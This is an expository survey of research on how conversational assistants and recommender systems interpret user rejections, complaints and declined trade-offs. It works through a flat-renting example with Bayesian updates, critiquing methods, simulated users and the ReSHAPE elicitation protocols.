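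A new request can look like a complaint. In one LMSYS conversation, a user expressed interest in how the assistant worked, received a general description, and then asked, "Can I make you on my own computer?" Mixtral labelled this as asking for clarification, while the human annotator considered it a new question. Don-Yehiya and colleagues admit that many such cases are debatable. Jin and colleagues describe a user who asked what wearing a hood signified in a fictional world, and then how its different social classes saw the practice. They count the second question as feedback because it shows what the first answer could have covered. But it could equally be the next thing the user wanted to know, in which case training on it would penalise a good answer.

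People also change their minds. Suppose the renter's partner decides to move in with her, and she writes, "No, two bedrooms." The message has the form of a correction, although the assistant was right to look for one bedroom. A real complaint from WildChat combines a correction with a changed request. A user asked for "a 2000 word essay" and then objected, "i said 2000 + word". The complaint was probably fair, since the essay ran to about 9,400 characters, or roughly 1,500 words. But the user had never said "2000+", and a detector that treats the complaint as accurate would record that the assistant had ignored an explicit minimum.

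Feedback may also concern an earlier answer. If the renter had responded to flat B with "The first one was nicer, but it cost too much," a system that ties every objection to the latest answer would record that flat B was too expensive, when it was the cheaper of the two. Liu and colleagues assume that feedback always concerns the latest answer, and list this among their limitations. A single message can also contain two reactions, such as praise for an answer followed by a request to continue it. They found two reactions in only 5 of 443 messages and kept one label for each message, prioritizing corrections because they carry the most information.

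The hardest case to find is a user who gives up without saying so. Don-Yehiya and colleagues took their feedback types from an earlier scheme that also had a label for users who ignore an error and carry on. They dropped that label because there is no text to mark, and a reader can recognise such a case only by knowing that the answer was wrong.

### Signs of dissatisfaction outside the words

Gooding and Grefenstette (2025), in *Interaction Dynamics as a Reward Signal for LLMs*, looked for signs of dissatisfaction in how a conversation unfolds. Their method, TRACE, uses a model to convert each message into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that is similar for messages with similar meanings. The distance between two messages' embeddings measures how far the conversation has moved between them. For example, if two of the assistant's answers are nearly identical, it may be stuck, and if its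 answers drift further and further from the user's questions, it is probably losing track of what the user wants. TRACE combines these distances with the timing and number of turns.

The data came from about 2,100 conversations on more than twenty kinds of task. Participants stated their goal and rated each conversation on a five-point scale. The researchers trained a model to predict the ratings from the TRACE measurements alone. They then tested whether it could pick the higher-rated of two conversations, using people whose conversations it had not seen.

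| Information used | Correct picks |
|---|---|
| TRACE measurements | 68.20% |
| A language model's reading of the transcript | 70.04% |
| Both | 80.17% |

Guessing would score 50%. TRACE and the language model did about equally well, but combining them helped because their predictions differed for 38.7% of the pairs. TRACE was better on creative tasks (74.4% against 67.5%). The language model was better on accessibility support, where people said more openly whether they were satisfied. Some of the combined model's advantage may come from being trained on these participants' ratings, since the language model was only prompted.

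One of their examples shows what a text detector could miss. A user wanted a casual chat about what was on television. The assistant named the wrong episode and still couldn't find the right one after the user pointed out the mistake. The user changed the subject and left a few messages later with "Thanks for talking to me." A detector looking for the five types could easily mark the ending as praise. TRACE registers the assistant's near-identical apologies, the sudden change of subject and the distance between the last topic and the original goal.

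TRACE can't replace the labelled spans, however, because it estimates how satisfied someone was with a whole conversation, not which answer disappointed them or what they wanted instead. Several of its measurements also depend on a written goal, which ordinary users don't provide. It would be most useful for guessing which of the conversations that users left without comment were failures, so that a developer doesn't count them all as successes.

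### Wrong answers and matters of taste

Even a perfectly detected correction can mislead a system that learns from it. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, describe a user who asks for a pasta recipe and later says that it should be vegan. Under the five types, this is an error with a correction, but the assistant made no error, because nobody had mentioned a vegan diet. Like the renter's "too expensive", the feedback belongs in that user's profile, not in training data for everyone.

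Now suppose the user had asked for a *vegan* pasta recipe and the assistant had included parmesan. The complaint could be word for word the same, but the answer would be wrong for anyone who made that request. A program given only the complaint can't tell the two cases apart, because the difference is in the original request. Don-Yehiya and colleagues therefore added a second step, in which they used a language model to filter for feedback that should apply to all future users who ask the same question. This step kept about half of the cases.

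Jin and colleagues used a language model to summarise the preferences of 5,000 WildChat users from their conversations. In the summaries, 84.5% of users preferred a serious, formal tone and only 4.9% a casual one, so formality might seem safe to treat as a general rule. Users were much more divided on length. 49.9% preferred full answers and 36.0% concise ones, so one user's complaint that an answer is "too long" would be a poor guide to what others want.

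## What a rejection says about a person's preferences

Suppose the assistant does not know whether the renter cares most about rent or about her commute, and gives each possibility a probability of 0.5. It offers her flat A, which is expensive but fairly near her office, and she turns it down. A renter who cares most about rent would refuse such a flat with probability 0.8, and a renter who cares most about her commute would refuse it with probability 0.3. By Bayes' rule, the probability that she cares most about rent becomes

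$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.8}{0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.3} \approx 0.73$$

She then adds, "Too expensive." Among renters who refuse such a flat, 70% of those who care most about rent would say this, and 10% of those who care most about their commute. The probability rises again:

$$\frac{0.73 \times 0.7}{0.73 \times 0.7 + 0.27 \times 0.1} \approx 0.95$$

The two steps are easier to compare as odds, which start at 1 to 1. Her refusal multiplies the odds by 0.8/0.3, or about 2.7, and her two-word reason multiplies them by 0.7/0.1, or 7. In this example, her reason is much stronger evidence than her refusal.

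These probabilities are invented, and a real assistant would have to estimate them from other people's conversations. The final probability is fairly sensitive to them. If 30% of the commute-minded renters also said "too expensive", perhaps because it is an easy excuse, it would be 0.86.

A bigger problem is that the calculation allows only two explanations. Perhaps the renter dislikes ground-floor bedrooms, and the assistant offers her four expensive ground-floor flats near her office. She refuses all four because of the bedrooms but doesn't tell the assistant why. Each refusal multiplies the odds that she cares most about rent by 2.7, so the assistant ends up 98% sure that she does.

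Most recommender systems describe each user and each item by a *vector*, a list of numbers, rather than keeping a list of hypotheses like this. They multiply the two vectors to get a score, as Hu and colleagues did for television shows, and change the numbers after a rejection. The main methods for doing this date from 2020 to 2022. Language models now do much of the interpretation of refusals, but it is easier to see where the inference goes wrong in the older formulas.

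### Rejected items as negative examples

In Estimation-Action-Reflection, the system that Lei and colleagues built, the score of item v for user u is

$$\hat{y}(u,v) = u^\top v + \sum_{p \in P_u} v^\top p$$

where P_u is the set of attributes that the user has said she wants in this conversation. When she rejects a list, the system pairs each rejected item v′ with items v that she chose in the past. It then adjusts the vectors to minimise

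$$-\sum_{(v,\,v')} \ln \sigma\big(\hat{y}(u,v) - \hat{y}(u,v')\big) + \lambda \lVert \Theta \rVert^2$$

The function σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1, Θ stands for all the vectors, and the λ term again discourages extreme values. The formula makes large adjustments only where the ranking was badly wrong. If a rejected item had scored one point above a past favourite, the adjustment for that pair has a strength of 0.73. If it had scored three points below, the strength is 0.05.

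The system uses past favourites because it does not know what the user wants now. This could backfire for someone who has always listened to jazz but wants techno tonight, since every rejection would pull the system's estimate of what she wants back towards jazz.

Lei and colleagues tested the system on simulated users, each based on a record of a person visiting a business on Yelp or listening to an artist on LastFM. The simulated user's target was that business or artist. It answered questions about the target's attributes truthfully and rejected every list of ten that left the target out. On LastFM, the system found the target within 15 turns in 42.9% of conversations, compared with 39.3% without the rejection update. On Yelp, the figures were 97.1% and 97.0%.

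Results for individual items suggest why the update did so little on Yelp. It often pushed the target down the ranking, especially when the target was already high but not in the top ten. The likely reason is that the items just above the target resemble it, so a penalty on them also lowers the target. These "bad updates" were more common for users whose tastes the model already predicted well, and it predicted tastes better on Yelp than on LastFM. Learning from rejections therefore seems to help most when the system has little information about the person.

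Rejections were also a poor substitute for questions. One system in the comparison asked no questions, recommended items at every turn and learned only from the lists that users rejected. It succeeded in 20.9% of conversations on LastFM and 27.1% on Yelp. A system that followed a simple rule of asking about the most uncertain attribute succeeded in 29.0% and 91.9%. The gap on Yelp is so large partly because users there could pick several attributes from a menu in a single turn.

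### Promoting the next items on the list

A rejected list also gives some information about the items below it. If the ranking was roughly right, the item that the person wants is probably not far down. Haque and Wang (2022), in *Rethinking Conversational Recommendations*, used this idea in a system built on decision trees, which are sequences of yes-or-no questions where each answer determines the next question. The answers give the system a vector s_t, its current estimate of what the user is looking for. After a rejection, it computes

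$$s_{t+1} = s_t + \frac{\alpha_p}{|I_p|} \sum_{i \in I_p} v_i - \frac{\alpha_n}{|I_r|} \sum_{i \in I_r} v_i$$

Here I_r is the rejected list, I_p is the next ten items in the ranking, and each v_i is an item's vector. The estimate moves away from the average rejected item and towards the average of the next ten. Haque and Wang set α_n to 0.01 and α_p to 0.001, so the move away is weighted ten times as heavily as the move towards.

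The table compares both systems with and without their rejection updates. The two LastFM rows cannot be compared with each other because Haque and Wang allowed only 10 turns and used a different simulated user, which confirmed only some of the target's attributes.

| System | Data | Success without update | Success with update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lei and colleagues | LastFM (music) | 39.3% | 42.9% |
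| Lei and colleagues | Yelp (businesses) | 97.0% | 97.1% |
| Haque and Wang | LastFM (music) | 70.4% | 71.9% |
| Haque and Wang | BookRec (books) | 35.0% | 43.8% |
| Haque and Wang | MovieLens (films) | 59.5% | 69.2% |

Haque and Wang's vector update clearly helped with books and films. But their system also responds to a rejection by moving to a new tree and asking more questions. When they limited it to a single tree, success fell to 34.9% on LastFM, 11.7% on BookRec and 22.3% on MovieLens. Asking another question after a rejection helped far more than updating the vector.

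### Which attribute was at fault

Neither formula includes the user's reason for saying no. Suppose an assistant scores flats on cheapness and closeness to work, with 0 for an average flat, and currently estimates a renter's weights as 1 for cheapness and 2 for closeness. The assistant offers her flat A, which scores highest, and she refuses it. The remaining flats are E, which has an average rent and is close to her office, and F, which is cheap but no closer than average.

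| Flat | Cheapness | Closeness | Score before | Score after penalising flat A | Score after "too expensive" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1 | 3 | 5 | 0 | 4.5 |
| E | 0 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| F | 2 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 3 |

The assistant penalises flat A by subtracting half of the flat's vector from the renter's. Her weight on cheapness rises from 1 to 1.5, which is reasonable, but her weight on closeness falls from 2 to 0.5, as if she had complained that the flat was too close to her office. The assistant now offers flat F. If it had used what she said and changed only the weight on cheapness, it would have offered flat E, which is cheaper than A and still close to work.

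The error comes from treating every attribute of the rejected item as equally responsible for the rejection. *Interactive Recommendation Agent with Active User Commands* (Tang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a general weakness of recommenders that learn from likes and dislikes.

A system can sometimes narrow down the cause of a rejection from what the user has already said. If the renter has confirmed that she wants to live near work, she is unlikely to have refused flat A because it is close. FPAN, a 2021 extension of Estimation-Action-Reflection, compares a user's answers about attributes with her reactions to items to identify what caused a rejection. In Haque and Wang's tests, it found the target in 50.8% of LastFM conversations, compared with 42.8% for the original. It also did better on books (39.7% against 32.0%) and films (58.9% against 55.2%). Some of that gain may come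 from FPAN's different handling of positive feedback.

### Shifting the estimate along a named attribute

The simplest solution is to let people say what is wrong with a recommendation. Recommender researchers call this *critiquing*, and Jannach and colleagues trace it to a 1982 proposal for reformulating database queries. In later systems, users saw a recommendation early on and could press a button such as "less $$". This works for price, which is in the database, but a system can't act on a complaint that a restaurant is too busy unless someone has recorded how busy each restaurant is.

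*Latent critiquing* gets such attributes from customer reviews. In Li, Sanner and colleagues (2020), *A Ranking Optimization Approach to Latent Linear Critiquing for Conversational Recommender Systems*, a program extracts common phrases from the reviews, such as "cheap", "busy" and "fried rice". It then learns to predict each user's vector from the phrases that the user tends to write. This gives every phrase a direction in the same space as the users and items. When a user criticises a phrase, the system creates a vector that represents disliking it, and combines that vector with the one from her history:

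$$z = \theta_0 z_u + \theta_1 z_1 + \dots + \theta_T z_T$$

Here z_u is the vector from her history, z₁ to z_T represent her critiques so far, and the θs determine how much each one counts.

In one simulated session, the target was a shop selling gelato and milk tea. The system suggested a Mexican restaurant, a sandwich shop and a cheesecake shop, and the simulated user criticised "taco", "pork" and "cake" in turn. The system then found the gelato shop. The user's history of liking desserts helped, since none of the three complaints mentioned ice cream.

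If the θs give all the vectors equal weight, items with the criticised phrase may not fall in the ranking. An earlier version chose the θs to maximise the score gap between items with and without the phrase, but this tends to push each critique's weight to its limit, −1 or +1. Li, Sanner and colleagues instead required the scores of items with the phrase to fall and the scores of other items to rise. They penalised violations of this rule, gave no extra reward for large gaps and otherwise kept the weights close to equal.

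The table shows how often the target reached the top 20 within ten critiques when the simulated user complained about whatever differed most from the target.

| Choice of weights | Yelp | Beer reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 8.6% | 10.9% |
| Largest score gap | 7.6% | 10.7% |
| Ranking rule | 13.4% | 17.7% |

The elaborate method of maximising the gap did no better than equal weights. But all three versions use the critiques, so these figures show the effect of the weighting, not how much the critiques contribute.

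Yang, Shen and Sanner (2021), in *Bayesian Critiquing with Keyphrase Activation Vectors for VAE-based Recommender Systems*, brought latent critiquing closer to the calculation at the start of this section. Their system represents a user's tastes as a bell curve over possible vectors, with a mean μ and a spread Σ. To find the direction v_k for a phrase k, they train a classifier to separate items that have the phrase from items that don't. Each critique then updates the curve:

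$$\Sigma_{t+1} = \left(\Sigma_t^{-1} + \tau\, v_k v_k^\top\right)^{-1}, \qquad \mu_{t+1} = \Sigma_{t+1}\left(\Sigma_t^{-1}\mu_t + \tau\, y_k v_k\right)$$

The number y_k is the level of liking that the critique implies, which is low for a complaint, and τ is the weight the system gives it. Along a single direction, the new estimate is a weighted average of the old estimate and y_k. Suppose the system puts the renter's liking for expensive flats at 0.5 with a variance of 1, and sets y_k to −1 for "too expensive". With τ = 1 the estimate moves to −0.25, and with τ = 0.1 it moves only to 0.36. τ plays much the same role as β in the formula of Jeon and colleagues, and neither is observed directly.

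In simulations with film and restaurant data, this method's lead over an older critiquing system grew with each round. The method stayed ahead even when the simulated users gave random critiques 30% or 50% of the time. The simulated users also asked for *more* of some attributes, so the improvement does not come from complaints alone.

Even when a person names the reason for a rejection, the system may penalise other attributes too. If most of the expensive flats in a city are near stations, a classifier that learns to recognise expensive flats will probably partly learn to recognise flats near stations. The complaint "too expensive" would then lower the ranking of flats near stations, including cheap ones.

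### Removing items the person would have liked

A system can treat a critique as *soft* evidence, which lowers the scores of items with the criticised aspect, or as a *hard* filter, which removes them. Li, Majumder and McAuley (2021), in *Self-Supervised Bot Play for Conversational Recommendation with Justifications*, compared the two approaches on books, beer and music. With soft critiques, even the best model reached the target in only 6–15% of sessions. With a hard filter that removed every item whose reviews mentioned the criticised aspect, the system succeeded in 70.7% of sessions for beer and 57.0% for books.

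Their experiment also comes close to testing latent critiquing with and without the vector shift. One version only deleted items, while another also used the critique to re-rank the remaining items. Re-ranking improved the results on all three datasets, which suggests that a complaint about one aspect is also evidence of a person's other tastes.

The hard filter succeeded in large part because the simulated users criticised only aspects that no review of the target mentioned, so the filter could never remove the target. Real people are less consistent. Li, Majumder and McAuley give the example of a song that earlier listeners called dispassionate but a new listener might find emotional and enjoy. If she had complained that another song was dispassionate, a hard filter would have removed this one before she heard it.

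Many complaints are a matter of degree. *On Interpretation and Measurement of Soft Attributes for Recommendation* (2021) aims to measure how far an attribute applies to each item, unlike systems that suppress every item matching a criticised phrase. Someone who finds a film too violent may be happy with one that contains a single fight. A renter who turns down a flat at £1,900 as too expensive might gladly take one at £1,750, even if a site labels both "expensive".

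### Language models that interpret the refusal

Newer systems use language models to determine what a complaint refers to and how strictly to apply it. Tang and colleagues at Renmin University of China, the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences and Alibaba developed RecBot, which lets shoppers type comments into an ordinary shopping feed. About 57% of the comments on their platform were negative. One language model, the parser, sorts each comment into what the shopper wants and what she wants to avoid. It then divides both groups into hard constraints that the system can check directly, such as "under $50", and soft ones, such as a liking for romantic films.

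A second model, the planner, chooses tools to carry out these instructions. A filter removes items that break a hard constraint, and an "attenuator" reduces the scores of items that match a soft dislike. Separate tools reward good matches and combine the scores. "Too expensive" would probably be hard to classify, because it sounds like a hard constraint but contains no number. A limit just below flat A's rent would let through a flat at £1,890, while a guess of £1,600 might remove flats the renter would have taken.

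RecBot ran on the homepage of a large shopping platform in a three-month trial. Negative feedback fell by 0.71% and the value of sales rose by 1.40%. The trial tested the whole system, including its handling of positive requests, so it does not show how much of the improvement came from better reading of rejections.

Other recent designs store the person's reasons for longer. In *Self-Distilled Reinforcement Learning for Co-Evolving Agentic Recommender Systems* (2026), each reaction consists of an action (click, star, skip or dislike), a strength between 0 and 1, and a reason in words, so a skip no longer has to count as a weak dislike. *Experience-Driven Online Learning for Agentic Recommender Systems* (2026) also keeps the system's own reason for each recommendation, so that later choices can reflect what failed and why. In both designs, a second AI agent plays the user.

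Nair, Wu and Wang (2026) report in *Prompt Optimization for User Simulation in Conversational Recommender Systems* that simulated users based on language models tend to accept most film recommendations, whatever their stated preferences, while real users reject nearly half. A recommender trained on these simulated users will therefore see too few rejections. The rule-based simulated users in the older tests reject too much, because they refuse everything except one target, even when a real person might have accepted something similar.

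In *User Simulator-Guided Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Reasoning LLM-based Conversational Recommendation*, Xiang, Pan and Wei (2026) use a simulated user even while serving a real one. The simulator predicts from the conversation how the person would react to a list, and the recommender revises the list before making its final suggestion. This saves the person from rejecting several lists herself. But the simulator can be wrong about what she wants, and one wrong prediction affects every later round. In their example, an older simulator wrongly infers that a user likes comedies, and the recommendations move further and further from her real tastes. They make their recommender less sensitive to such errors by training it with reinforcement learning, which rewards good recommendations over several rounds of imperfect feedback.

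### "Not now" and "never"

The renter might refuse a flat because she cannot move until March. None of the formulas above includes a date, so the penalty stays in her vector until later feedback happens to reverse it. A designer could let penalties fade with time, but that would be wrong for deal-breakers, because a renter with a dog will still need a pet-friendly flat next month.

Logs of dislikes are a poor guide to which refusals last, because filtering out what users reject leaves them little chance to reject it again. According to *CoNRec* (2026), which uses language models to predict what people will reject, only 7% of users' next dislikes fell into the category they had disliked most. Counting all dislikes over the following seven days raised the figure to 18%. The platform had probably already removed items of the kinds that users kept rejecting, so these low figures don't establish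 that most dislikes are passing moods.

People also form preferences during the search. *Beyond expert users* (2026) builds a simulated shopper who starts with no opinion on some features and forms one after the assistant brings them up. It acknowledges that real people are less stable than its shopper and may change a preference they had already settled. An early refusal may therefore come from someone who does not yet know what is available. If the renter turns down flat A and then learns that every one-bedroom flat near her office costs at least £1,850, she may want to see flat A again.

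RecBot handles explicit changes of mind. When a new comment contradicts an old one, its parser looks for phrases such as "instead of" or "no longer interested in" and replaces only the preference that changed. It can't detect a change that the person doesn't mention. An assistant could solve this by occasionally asking whether an old objection still holds, which would take one turn.

### Searches that lose the "not"

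Even an assistant that understands a refusal correctly can go wrong when it searches for an alternative. Suppose it uses the renter's words, "flat not in the centre", as the query. A search engine that counts matching words would find four of the five in a listing headed "Flat in the centre" and only one in "Flat near East Croydon station", so it would rank the kind of flat she had refused above the other.

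Retrieval models that compare embeddings take in the whole sentence, so they can do better than this. But they still rank listings by similarity to the query, and a sentence about not living in the centre is largely about the centre. Xiang and colleagues use a retriever that embeds the conversation, the simulated user's feedback and the recommender's summary of the user's tastes together, then looks for similar items. If the feedback is "no more comedies", the word "comedies" becomes part of the query.

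Item descriptions can contain the same mistake. Li, Majumder and McAuley record only whether a phrase appears in an item's reviews. A beer whose reviewers wrote "not sweet" could therefore count as "sweet", and a drinker who complained about sweetness would never see it.

A safer method is to leave refusals out of the search text. The assistant searches for "one-bedroom flat near the office", then removes flats in the centre or ranks them lower. RecBot's separate lists of likes and dislikes work this way. But the parser still has to put each phrase in the right list, and it can't rely on the word "not" because "not the centre" is a refusal, while the film fan's "not comedies" was a request.

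## What a declined trade-off says about a person's priorities

When the renter turned down flat B, the assistant could not tell whether she was comparing it with flat A or with carrying on her search. Suppose she is now ready to take flat G, which costs £1,600 a month and is 25 minutes from her office. Before she signs, the assistant offers her three other flats, one at a time, each with a lower rent and a longer commute than G. If she says no, she keeps G, so each answer is a choice between two known flats.

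Moving from G to a flat that is t minutes further away and s pounds cheaper changes her utility by

$$\Delta u = w_r s - w_c t$$

where w_r is her weight on a pound of rent and w_c her weight on a minute of commuting. If she declines, the loss outweighs the gain, so

$$\frac{w_c}{w_r} > \frac{s}{t}$$

If she accepts, the ratio is at most s/t. Her answers can reveal only the ratio, because doubling both weights would not change any of her choices.

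| Extra commute | Rent saved each month | Her answer | What a minute is worth to her |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | £200 | No | More than £10 |
| 10 minutes | £250 | Yes | At most £25 |
| 20 minutes | £600 | No | More than £30 |

Her first two answers imply that she values a minute at between £10 and £25. If so, she should take the third flat, because it would save her £600 and she values the 20 minutes she would lose at no more than £500. She declines it, so no constant value per minute fits all three answers.

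### When no single rate fits

The obvious fix is to let the cost of a minute change as the commute gets longer. The first ten extra minutes cost her at most £250, and all twenty cost her more than £600, so the second ten must cost more than £350. That is over £35 a minute, compared with at most £25 for the first ten.

*Coordinate-wise Polyhedral Method for Eliciting Multivariate Linear Utility and Univariate Nonlinear Utility* (2026) turns this reasoning into a general procedure. With several attributes, each comparison rules out some of the possible weights, and the method selects comparisons that narrow them down usefully. For a single attribute with nonlinear value, it splits the scale into segments and uses choices between gambles to estimate the increase in value over each one.

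The renter's commute may also have a limit, somewhere between 10 and 20 extra minutes. Perhaps she has to collect a child from a nursery that closes at six. Below the limit she would trade minutes for money at an ordinary rate, and beyond it she would refuse.

Alternatively, her third answer may have been a slip. With Jeon and colleagues' formula and β set to 1 per £100 of difference, the best-fitting constant rate is about £33 a minute, which gives her three answers a joint probability of 20%. For a renter who values a minute at £15 and refuses anything beyond 15 extra minutes, the probability is 73%. If both explanations looked equally likely beforehand, her answers make the limit a little under four times as likely as the slip. That is decent evidence, but much weaker than the flat contradiction in the table makes it seem.

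### Compensatory preferences and deal-breakers

A preference is *compensatory* if a large enough gain on one attribute can make up for a loss on another. The weighted sum assumes that preferences work this way, but deal-breakers don't, because no gain on another attribute can make up for them.

A strong priority can look like a deal-breaker. Brafman and Domshlak (2002), in *Introducing Variable Importance Tradeoffs into CP-Nets*, studied statements that one attribute matters more than another, such as a traveller who cares more about the length of a journey than about the airline. Under their strict definition, the traveller would accept any loss on the airline to avoid even the smallest loss on the journey. A renter who ranked her commute above her rent in this sense would have declined all three flats, but ours accepted the second. If she says "My commute matters more than the rent," an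 assistant should not assume she means it this strictly. Brafman and Domshlak also let importance depend on circumstances. Their traveller might put the journey first only when lecturing the next day, and the renter's limit might apply only on days when she goes to the office.

In practice, a deal-breaker can be hard to distinguish from a very large weight. Vente, Kimmig and colleagues (2020), in *Increasing negotiation performance at the edge of the network*, simulated negotiating programs and gave them deal-breakers by assigning certain options a value of −1,000, when the best possible deal was worth 100. Those programs still add up gains and losses, but they always refuse the bad options because no gain is large enough to compensate. The same could be true of the renter. If she weighed 20 extra minutes as heavily as £2,000 a month, she would turn down even a free flat, which is the best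 offer her landlord could make.

People sometimes refuse a trade because they consider it wrong even to think about it. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) cites Philip Tetlock's work on these *sacred values*, but its model treats all priorities as commensurable. The paper notes that non-negotiable values could be added as a rule about how people respond, but that this would assume they are only a matter of behaviour and not among a person's fundamental commitments. The distinction affects what an assistant should say next, because someone who wants more compensation may welcome a better offer, while a renter who has refused to give up her dog is unlikely to appreciate a further £300 off.

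*PieArena* (2026) tests whether language models can recognise such a case. In one negotiation, the owner of a site will sell only if the buyer preserves its current use, and the buyer insists on complete freedom to change it. Their price limits overlap, so a deal looks possible on price alone. The right response is to notice the conflict early and walk away. The researchers use this negotiation to screen models, keeping only those that end every run without a deal.

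### Which flat to offer next

To find out whether the renter has a limit or wanted more money, the assistant should keep the 20 extra minutes and increase the saving. Suppose it offers her a flat for £700, which saves her £900. If she accepts, the earlier saving was too small, and 20 minutes are worth between £600 and £900 to her. If she declines, a limit becomes more likely, although an even larger saving might have persuaded her.

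The assistant can also test a shorter commute. If the renter accepts 15 extra minutes for £600 less rent, the assistant learns that any limit she has on extra travel time is above 15 minutes. But she could also accept if she had no fixed limit and simply minded each extra minute more than the last, so her answer doesn't show which explanation is right.

A real one-bedroom flat at £700 would look like a scam, so the assistant could instead offer another kind of compensation, such as a second bedroom and a garden at G's rent. It could also ask, "Is there any rent at which you'd travel for 45 minutes?" Asking is quicker, but she may not know the answer until she sees a particular flat, and people don't always keep to the limits they state.

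### Disbelief, fatigue and bargaining

All these bounds depend on the renter having considered the offer and believed it. If she suspects that the £1,000 flat is damp or doesn't exist, her refusal isn't evidence that she values a minute at more than £30. The assistant can check for disbelief by giving her a reason for the low price, or arranging a viewing, and then repeating the offer.

She may also be tired of answering. One way to check is to offer her a flat that is both cheaper than G and closer to her office. She ought to want it however she weighs price against distance, so a refusal would suggest that something other than the trade-off explains her answers. But this adds another question, which is inconsiderate if she is already tired.

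*RealWorldShop* (Yang, Mao and colleagues, 2026) tested shopping assistants on simulated shoppers with a range of personalities. Between 27% and 32% of sessions with sceptical, impatient or hurried shoppers ended early, compared with 12% to 19% of sessions with more tolerant ones. The researchers wrote these personalities into the profiles, so the figures don't measure how common such people are. But the results suggest that an assistant could easily mistake a shopper's mood for a view about the product.

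The third possibility is that she is bargaining. If she thinks the landlord will come down further, she may refuse a flat she would gladly take. *Revenue Optimization in Posted-Price Auctions with Strategic Buyers* (2014) shows how much a buyer can gain from a single refusal of this kind. A seller might make repeated offers to a buyer who would pay up to £100, searching for her highest price by halving the range. If he starts at £50, she refuses and he trusts her answer, all his later offers will be below £50, less than half of what she would pay. According to *Learning Prices for Repeated Auctions with Strategic Buyers* (2013), a seller gains nothing by setting prices from a buyer's past behaviour if the buyer looks ahead and can respond strategically.

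A renter has little reason to bargain with an assistant that works for her, but she has more if it works for the landlord or if she suspects that it does.

### ReSHAPE: revising a request by showing plans

People's requests seldom include the trade-offs they would accept, partly because they haven't yet seen the options. In *How Should Planning Agents ReSHAPE Their Search Space?*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured how well language-model agents discover those trade-offs before planning begins. In the task, called ReSHAPE, an agent receives a request made up of separate conditions, consults a simulated user and revises the conditions. A separate planner then looks for a trip or a basket of shopping that satisfies them.

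A revised request can contain trade-offs of the form

$$c_i \lor (c_i^- \land c_j)$$

Here c_i is the original condition, c_i⁻ is a looser version of it, and c_j is a condition on a different attribute; ∨ means "or" and ∧ means "and". For example, a traveller might ask for a restaurant rating of 3.8 or higher, but accept 3.3 when the average meal costs less than $30. The renter's answer to the second offer has the same form: a commute of at most 25 minutes, or at most 35 if the rent is no more than £1,350.

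#### The simulated user

Each simulated user has a hidden profile with six preferences of low, medium or high importance, which count in the ratio 1 to 2 to 3. A plan gains utility where it does better than the user expects and loses utility where it falls short. Going over budget also costs utility: almost none for a tenth over, 0.2 for half over and 1 for double the budget. The user accepts a plan p if it meets the deal-breaker and

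$$U(p) \ge U(p_0^*) - 0.05$$

where p₀* is the best plan that the original request allows. The small allowance reflects the idea that people don't notice tiny differences. The deal-breaker is one of the conditions in the request, and the agent isn't told which one.

The agent has ten units of feedback. Asking about one attribute uses one unit, and so does showing the user a plan. Looking through the options and checking plans against the request uses none. The user accepts or declines each plan and may mention one good or bad aspect of it. If a plan violates the deal-breaker, the user always says so, which makes deal-breakers far easier to detect than with the renter, who said only "no".

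#### Four ways to spend the feedback

The researchers looked at how existing agents behaved and turned the four kinds of interaction they found into separate protocols.

| Protocol | What the agent does | After an accepted plan | After a declined plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask-before-Plan | Asks which direction the user prefers on an attribute, or how important it is | Shows no plans; revises after each answer | Shows no plans; revises after each answer |
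| Self-Directed Revision | Checks plans itself and revises without consulting the user | Gets no feedback | Gets no feedback |
| Exception Probing | Shows one plan at a time that the current request excludes | Loosens the condition that excluded it, or adds a trade-off if other features seem to explain the acceptance | Has no reason to let that plan in, but can use any concern the user mentions |
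| Trade-off Probing | Shows two plans that break the same condition, only one of which offers compensation | Depends on the answer to the other plan | Depends on the answer to the other plan |

In Exception Probing, one acceptance isn't supposed to justify deleting a condition, because it shows only that the condition was too strict for that plan. At each revision, the agent can also leave the request unchanged. If the request already allows every possible plan, the agent shows one it suspects the user won't like, and a refusal means the request is too loose.

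Trade-off Probing is closer to an experiment because the agent first writes down a hypothesized trade-off and what it will do after each possible pair of answers.

| Plan with compensation | Plan without it | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | Declined | Adds the trade-off to the request |
| Accepted | Accepted | Loosens the condition, with no compensation required |
| Declined | Declined | Changes nothing; next tries a smaller sacrifice, better compensation or another condition |
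| Declined | Accepted | Changes nothing; next tries another kind of compensation |

The renter's first and third answers form such a pair. Both flats added 20 minutes to her commute, one for £200 less and the other for £600 less, and she declined both. The agent would then try a shorter commute or a bigger saving. If she declined the more generous offer in two successive rounds, the agent would keep her current commute as a condition and test something else. This has much the same effect as declaring a longer commute a deal-breaker, though the protocol has no step for doing so.

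#### What the agents recovered

The researchers built 88 travel tasks and 87 shopping tasks, each with a trade-off that the user would accept but had not mentioned. For each task, they also wrote a reference request that included the trade-off. They scored each revision on recall (the share of acceptable plans it allowed) and precision (the share of allowed plans that were acceptable), giving more weight to plans that the user felt strongly about. The F1 score combines the two and is high only if both are high.

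Fourteen agents tried the travel tasks and eight tried the shopping tasks. None allowed more than 32% of the acceptable plans, while the reference requests allowed over 52%. Three-quarters of the agents' actions were asking questions or checking plans themselves, and only a tenth were showing plans to the user.

The researchers ran all four protocols on the travel tasks with the same model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, to compare them fairly. The last column shows how often the planner then found a plan that the user accepted.

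| Request or protocol | F1 | Precision | Recall | Accepted plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original request | 0.7 | 12.5 | 0.8 | 12% |
| Ask-before-Plan | 5.3 | 14.7 | 9.6 | 22% |
| Self-Directed Revision | 3.5 | 6.9 | 22.9 | 19% |
| Exception Probing | 15.0 | 14.2 | 43.6 | 35% |
| Trade-off Probing | 12.3 | 14.6 | 28.6 | 26% |
| Reference request | 21.5 | 26.5 | 53.8 | 55% |

Showing plans one at a time beat asking by 9.7 F1 points (95% confidence interval 5.0 to 15.0), and by 11.2 points with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Most of the benefit came early. After only the first judgement, Exception Probing doubled the acceptance rate of the original request.

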